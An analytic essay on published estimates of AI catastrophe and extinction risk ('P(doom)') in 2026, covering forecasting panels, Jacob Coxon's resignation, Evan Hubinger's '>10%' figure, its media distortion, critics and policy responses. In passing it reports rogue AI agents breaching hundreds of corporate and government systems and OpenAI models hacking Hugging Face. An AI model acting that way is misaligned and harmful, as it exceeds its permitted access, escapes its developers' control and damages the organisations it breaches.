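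Short-term forecasts can expose exaggeration. The expert panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. The panel also gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it came at all, would come by 2031, which implies a chance of about 16% by that year. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that another group of experts judged 18 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance each of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 under current trends. Their examples of catastrophic harm were over a million deaths, over $100 billion of damage and the collapse of democratic norms.

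If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe by 2030 would be more than 85%. The panel gave 16% for a much smaller event over a slightly longer period. Both groups could be reasonable if the 18 risks are strongly correlated, or if the second group was mainly thinking of harms such as the loss of democratic norms. Otherwise one group is badly wrong, and it will be clear by 2031 which one.

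Reasoning from small disasters to the largest is much harder. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a LessWrong post, arranged forecasts from prediction sites by size of disaster. On one site, the forecasts were 80% for a disaster with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and 25% for one with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. With counts of actual disasters instead of forecasts, a researcher could measure how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger and extrapolate to the largest, as astronomers do with asteroids.

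The answer would depend almost entirely on the slope of the line. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, which is 16 million times the panel's 50 deaths, or a little over seven factors of ten. The table starts from the panel's 62% for the small event, ignoring the part about damage, and shows what various slopes imply.

| Each tenfold rise in deaths cuts the chance by a factor of | Chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050 |
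|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 26 million |
| 3 | 0.02% |
| 2 | 0.4% |
| 1.6 | 2% |

The panel's median answer for the large event was 2%, which implies the very shallow slope in the bottom row. The experts evidently didn't think of the large catastrophe as a scaled-up accident. The causes they mentioned most often for the small event were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Most of their 2% must come from something else, so a long record of power cuts and software failures couldn't be used to test it.

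Incidents in which AI systems escape their makers' control are closer to what worried people fear. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that rogue agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, from four companies breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia that year. Dividing the number of breaches by the number of agents in use would give an observed frequency, like John Graunt's count of child deaths. It would show how often developers temporarily lose control, but not how often they would fail to regain it from a far more capable system.

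Each incident also affects the ones after it. OpenAI said in September that it would pause training of its most advanced models because of safety concerns. Some of the panel's forecasters expect smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything kills a tenth of humanity. If they are right, a run of small disasters would make a large one less likely, and extrapolating from the small ones would wrongly raise a forecaster's estimate. But a long quiet period might make companies careless.

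Researchers would also have to agree on what to count. Stephen Casper, a co-author of the Harvard study described in the Gazette, defines a major AI-enabled terrorist event as one with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, because some AI laws use similar thresholds. The forecasting panel's damage threshold is a hundred times higher. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion and hurt nobody would therefore count under Casper's definition but not under the panel's.

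Counting past events leaves out whatever hasn't happened yet. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem", and think the main difficulty is that analysts can't list the catastrophes they should assign probabilities to. They propose "dark speculation", in which one stage is to invent and refine catastrophic scenarios systematically and another is to estimate the likelihood and cost of each, as an insurer's underwriters would. This might well produce a better list, but the underwriters would still have to judge the probability of events that have never happened, and their experience with fires and shipwrecks would help them no more than a superforecaster's experience with elections.

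## What the public and policymakers take from the figures

In September 2026, one researcher's estimate reached millions of people who had probably never heard of P(doom). On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes his accusation that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. He also said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The parts of his post that news outlets quoted contain no percentage.

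Evan Hubinger gave the percentage a few hours later, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* He wrote that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He called the risk from existing models "low". A BBC report that Nairobi Law Monthly republished notes that he did not explain how an AI would attack humanity.

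On Wednesday, Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC programme Newsnight asked Geoffrey Hinton whether he agreed. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), he said that nobody knew how to estimate the risk but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". When he confirmed this to Derbyshire, she replied, "Wow... oh my God." NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he also said it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%.

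If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Hinton can rule out 1%. He may have meant that a person who says 1% claims to be 99% sure of survival, which is too sure about something that has never happened. But the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were even surer, at 0.38% for extinction by 2100, and not knowing the risk doesn't by itself show that they were foolish. Derbyshire had also supplied the number Hinton was judging, and Hinton might have found 5% or 20% just as reasonable. NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* reports that in a later interview he put the risk of catastrophic harm at 10 to 20% and called this more of a "gut feeling" than a scientific estimate.

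### From the post to the headlines

Hubinger had given a personal opinion, a minimum rather than an exact figure, and a deadline ten years away. Journalists altered all three.

The deadline was the detail that changed most often in retellings. The summary above The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the decade", although the article itself has it right. The summary of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* has "this decade". Even *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), in which the data newsletter writer Amanda Shendruk criticizes the figure, gives the deadline as 2030. Coxon had written about the end of the decade, so people may have attached Hubinger's number to Coxon's date. At a constant yearly risk, a 10% chance of extinction by the end of 2030 would be about 22% over ten years, roughly double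 the minimum Hubinger gave for that period.

Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, published on the local news site SFist, leaves Hubinger's "greater than" out of the headline. The page's description also says the 10% applies "without proper safeguards", a condition that does not appear in Hubinger's post. A reader could reasonably conclude that proper safeguards exist and that companies need only apply them, when Hubinger had just said that nobody at his company had a plan.

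Some outlets misreported who gave the estimate. The L.A. Times summary attributes it to "researchers". Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, did support Coxon, but the reports don't quote either of them giving a 10% estimate. A Chinese report based on Business Insider, 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), credits the figure to Coxon. Briefly News' *Shut It Down* (2026) describes Hubinger as a former employee, which makes him look like a whistle-blower, although he is still in charge of the work.

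The wording of news coverage could also make an opinion sound like a finding. The Fox Business headline, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026), attributed the estimate to the researcher, but the page's title said that a senior official "admits AI extinction risk is greater than 10 percent", which implies that the estimate is a fact. Axios wrote that leading researchers "calculate" the risk of extinction. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* was more careful, explaining that Hubinger was giving his own view and that Anthropic had not officially assigned a 10% probability to anything.

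Six outlets covered Hubinger's figure at some length: Axios, the BBC, CBS News, Fortune, the L.A. Times and Eastern Eye, a British weekly. None explained how he arrived at it or mentioned whether anyone had scored his forecasts. The L.A. Times asked "Is there really a 10% chance" in its headline, then described how AI might destroy humanity and why optimists disagree, without returning to the number. Eastern Eye, in *Why are companies unable to do anything*, took the estimate as given and asked what companies were doing about it. Axios came closest to a warning, saying that a 10% P(doom) inside a laboratory can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty".

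Readers were more likely to learn that nobody has a method for estimating these probabilities if they read about Hinton, because reports of his interview quoted him saying so. In October, Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) stated in its own words that scientific testing had not established Hinton's 10%.

### What the critics objected to

Jake Gold thinks most non-technical people who hear "10%" from an alignment science lead assume it is an expert estimate. He contrasts this with the Covid debates, in which epidemiologists had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms. He adds that Hubinger left college in 2019, and that the people who make these claims often know about alignment but not about biology, infrastructure or government. He also recommends an essay by the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, who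 thinks it is irresponsible for technologists to spread such fear.

The point about age is the weakest, and Gold's argument doesn't depend on it. Hinton is 78 and has worked on neural networks for decades, and he accepts much the same figure without a better method of estimating it. Gold wants researchers to keep warning people and explaining how things could go wrong, but without giving a percentage.

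Shendruk calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that nobody has measured anything, so the number rests only on the speaker's reputation, and that a median of many such numbers is no better. Her claim that experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's goes too far, since educated members of the public scored far below both the experts and the superforecasters on the tournament's first 38 questions. Those questions weren't about extinction, though, and she can fairly quote the admission in AI Impacts' own survey report that specialists have often forecast poorly.

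She also thinks that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, has more than 1,600, including a fraud that used deepfakes of the Canadian prime minister to help cheat an 86-year-old woman out of nearly a million dollars. She may be right about the distraction, but the evidence from September doesn't clearly support it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from about that time, 77% of respondents worried that data centres would raise their electricity rates, so people seem able to worry about their bills and extinction at the same time.

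Tim Harford asks what such forecasts are for. Some are small talk, and some are bids for attention or reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, made his name by advertising his successes, though the ideas he borrowed from Isaac Newton didn't work especially well. Harford also retells a story from Carissa Véliz's book *Prophecy* about a court astrologer whom Louis XI of France meant to execute. The king asked him when he himself would die, and the astrologer said it would be three days before the king. The forecast saved his life whether or not it was true.

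Harford also argues that even a perfect estimate could be useless. A large computer manufacturer once forecast the world's demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second. Its planners didn't ask whether people would want that power in mainframes, which the company sold, or in laptops and game consoles, so the forecast could have been exactly right and still not helped them. Similarly, a government that knew the risk was 10% would not know whether to spend its money on vaccines, computer security or a treaty. Harford wonders whether the "ritual exchange" of P(doom) estimates starts serious conversations about AI or helps people avoid them.

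### The case for saying it anyway

If Hubinger, the head of alignment science at a leading company, really believes the chance is above 10% but says only that AI carries "serious risks", most people will probably think he means a much smaller chance. On this argument, he would mislead the public more by withholding the number than by stating it.

In a passage that 凤凰网 quotes, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words in the press to sound reasonable, and that he has heard the same people express fear in private. Marks claimed, in a post that the computer scientist Cal Newport reproduces, that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If they are right, the public had been getting a softened version of these employees' views, and Hubinger corrected it. But nobody has surveyed these employees, so outsiders have only the word of two people who agree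 with each other.

Hinton defended his numbers in an October interview with the Guardian. He complained that critics had accused him of predicting that AI will wipe out humanity, when he was only describing a serious possibility. "The point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk," he said, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*. He added that nobody would board a bus if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing.

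That defence concedes a good deal to the critics, because if a number is meant to convey that a risk is serious, 5% or 20% would work as well as 10%, and nobody should read 10% as a measurement. Words can be imprecise too. According to the BBC, Anthropic's safety report of August 2026 rates the risk of its models tampering with an organisation's systems as "low", which could mean one in fifty or one in a million.

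The bus comparison is powerful because people know how a transport company could arrive at such a figure, using crash records and brake inspections. Axios makes the same comparison with Boeing, imagining its head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Hubinger's job sounds similar, but he has no comparable record of past failures to draw on. The comparison also leaves out what people would give up by refusing AI, since a passenger can usually wait for the next bus. One answer is Hinton's point to the Guardian that there is no second chance if AI takes over.

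Hubinger could have explained in one more sentence what sort of number he was giving, without being any less sincere: "This is a gut feeling, nobody knows how to calculate it, and some well-informed people put it below 1%." Such a caveat may not do much against a startling figure, since Hinton told Derbyshire that nobody knew how to estimate the risk and she still gasped at the 10%. But the sentence would at least have given reporters a caveat to quote.

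A frank estimate can also provoke a reaction its author didn't intend. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport treats Hubinger's post as a confession that Anthropic is building a weapon it can't control. Newport doesn't believe that agents built on today's language models can become superintelligent. He thinks the real danger comes from a narrow class of agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few restraints, and he wants companies to stop developing them. Although he rejects the reasoning behind the 10% estimate, the post made him angrier at Anthropic and more willing to ask Congress to act.

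### What experiments on numbers and trust can tell us

Gold and Shendruk both assume that a percentage makes a speaker sound more authoritative. In related work, the psychologists Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer reported in 2014 that people treat a precise number as a sign that the speaker is confident. For example, someone who puts a mountain's height at 5,893 metres seems surer than someone who says 6,000.

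This result helps the critics less than one might expect, because Jerez-Fernandez and her colleagues compared exact numbers with round ones. It suggests that the blogger who calculated 30.63%, or Yudkowsky with his 99.5%, would sound more certain than Hubinger did with a round 10%. The critics make a different claim, that any percentage, round or not, impresses people more than words do, particularly when it comes from a person with a technical title.

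In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, on how admitting uncertainty affects trust. The 5,780 participants read facts and figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the information was. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came when the uncertainty was stated in words, and numerical ranges reduced trust very little.

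This should give some comfort to experts who fear that admitting uncertainty will ruin their credibility. Hubinger could probably have written "somewhere between 2% and 40%" without losing much of his audience's trust. But van der Bles and colleagues used figures about the present state of the world, for which researchers can calculate a margin of error from data, and nobody can calculate one for P(doom). Keeping people's trust is also good only when the number is trustworthy, and Gold would presumably welcome a caveat that made people trust the 10% less.

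Neither set of experiments tested a probability of catastrophe from a person whose job suggests special knowledge. An inexpensive experiment could do so. Participants would be randomly assigned to read that there is "a serious risk", "a more than 10% chance" or "a more than 10% chance, which is only my gut feeling", from either an alignment researcher or an unnamed member of the public. They would then say how they thought the speaker had reached that view. If people who saw the researcher's 10% without the caveat were much more likely to answer "from data" or "from a model", Gold would be right about what listeners assume.

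### Numbers as badges

If Isaac King is right that P(doom) has become a badge of membership, the figures are hard to interpret. In a 2024 study that gives this idea some background, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe the AI safety community as overlapping groups, with roots in effective altruism and the study of existential risk, whose community-building and research reinforce each other. Forecasting is one of the four activities they examine, along with online forums and careers advice, safety research, and prize competitions.

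A person in such a community has friends, employers and funders who take extinction seriously, so they have an obvious reason not to give a probability as low as 0.01%. The person has also read far more of the arguments than most people. Ahmed and colleagues' analysis can explain how beliefs spread in these communities, but it doesn't compare what members say publicly with what they privately think.

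A very low figure can also signal which side someone is on. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, has put the chance of AI destroying the world by 2030 at 0%. Geo News reports that he said of Hinton's 10%, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." That is true, and the same applies to a chief executive's figure. Huang's number has no more method behind it than Hinton's, although his earlier deadline makes a low number easier to defend. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's AI models, whose forecasts show far more risk later in the century, put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 below half a per cent. Shendruk lists Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at "above 0%", which rules out only zero.

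Each side accuses the other of self-interest. Hinton told NDTV Profit that Huang has a large financial interest in selling more chips. According to Axios, many people took Hubinger's post, which came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, for either a blunder or fear marketing. The L.A. Times reports a related suspicion that the biggest companies want regulation because it would hinder new competitors. Coxon denied in advance that his warning was a marketing stunt, and he had at least resigned shortly before the share sale.

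A personal sacrifice, like Coxon's resignation, is some evidence that a belief is sincere. Comparing named and anonymous answers would provide more. If people give figures to signal which group they belong to, safety researchers should give higher numbers under their own names than in an anonymous survey, and sceptical executives should give lower ones. Coxon's claim about private fears implies that some executives do give lower numbers publicly. Following people who change jobs would also help. If a researcher's estimate falls soon after they leave a safety team for a chip company, with no relevant news in between, the earlier estimate probably reflected the group's opinion at least in part.

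Even these tests would leave some cases unclear. The concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, for example, might have followed leading alignment researchers out of loyalty or trust. Both motives would produce the same answer, and even a sincere answer could still be inaccurate.

### When 15% is the optimistic answer

In 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, which regulates consumer protection and competition, gave a P(doom) of about 15% and presented it as optimism. Her figure is about one and a half times the one that made Derbyshire say "oh my God".

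Audiences react differently to the same estimate mostly because they compare it with different things. Among people who regularly discuss these estimates, 50% is unremarkable, and somebody who says 15% expects things to turn out well. Most viewers of a news programme have never compared such estimates, so they judge a 10% chance of death against the risks of flying or taking a medicine. A journalist who puts Khan's number and Hubinger's in one list therefore shows that they roughly agree about the odds, but hides that one of them was reassuring people and the other was warning them.

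A low estimate doesn't always mean that a person opposes strict rules. One of the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study considered 1% a high risk, and may well have wanted stricter rules than someone who says 15% and feels hopeful. A politician who wants to know what policies an expert recommends has to ask about them separately.

### What politicians did with the figure

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that politicians reacted within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister urged an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, arranged a briefing for his colleagues. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in their October preface to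 *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that talk of P(doom) is driving policy attention "to an unprecedented degree".

The figures have drawn attention, but the main measures don't appear to rest on a probability. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked the company Hugging Face, members of the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let Congress switch off AI models that threaten the public. Sanders wrote to AI companies in August to ask for a pause, and followed with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would forbid developing superintelligence until a federal regulator had set safety rules. In the week of Hubinger's post, California's governor signed laws on independent verification of AI systems and a register of AI auditors. The L.A. Times and CBS News don't cite a percentage as a reason for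 any of these measures. When CBS News asked the UK's AI Security Institute about Coxon's claims, a government spokesperson talked about testing models and grounding decisions in evidence.

A register of auditors and a duty to report dangerous incidents can both be justified without a P(doom). Sanders's ban is different because it would be a great loss if the risk were negligible. Its supporters have to persuade people that the danger is large, and they can use a famous "10%" to do so without anyone having to defend the figure in a hearing. Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about legitimacy applies most here, and a senator who repeats the figure in a speech should at least say that it is one man's opinion.

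It is also hard to know how much the percentage contributed. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024, which Lichtenberg calls nearly identical to Coxon's, got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's, from Anthropic in February 2026, got about a million in two days. Coxon's passed 100 million, while Hubinger's, which included the percentage, had passed 10 million when the BBC wrote about it. These counts may have been taken at different times, but the post that spread furthest was apparently Coxon's, which gave no figure. Hinton had been saying 10 to 20% since at least June 2024 without a similar response from senators.

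Lichtenberg thinks the audience had changed. Public opinion had turned against data centres early in 2026, and by September 64% of Americans in one poll said that building them rapidly was not a good thing. He also offers a less flattering explanation, the "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for a process in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, and they repeat it because it seems plausible. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 100 million views are no evidence about whether Coxon is right. They may also make agreement look wider than it is, because a person who hears "more than 10%" from a newspaper, a senator and a friend has probably heard Hubinger's opinion three times.
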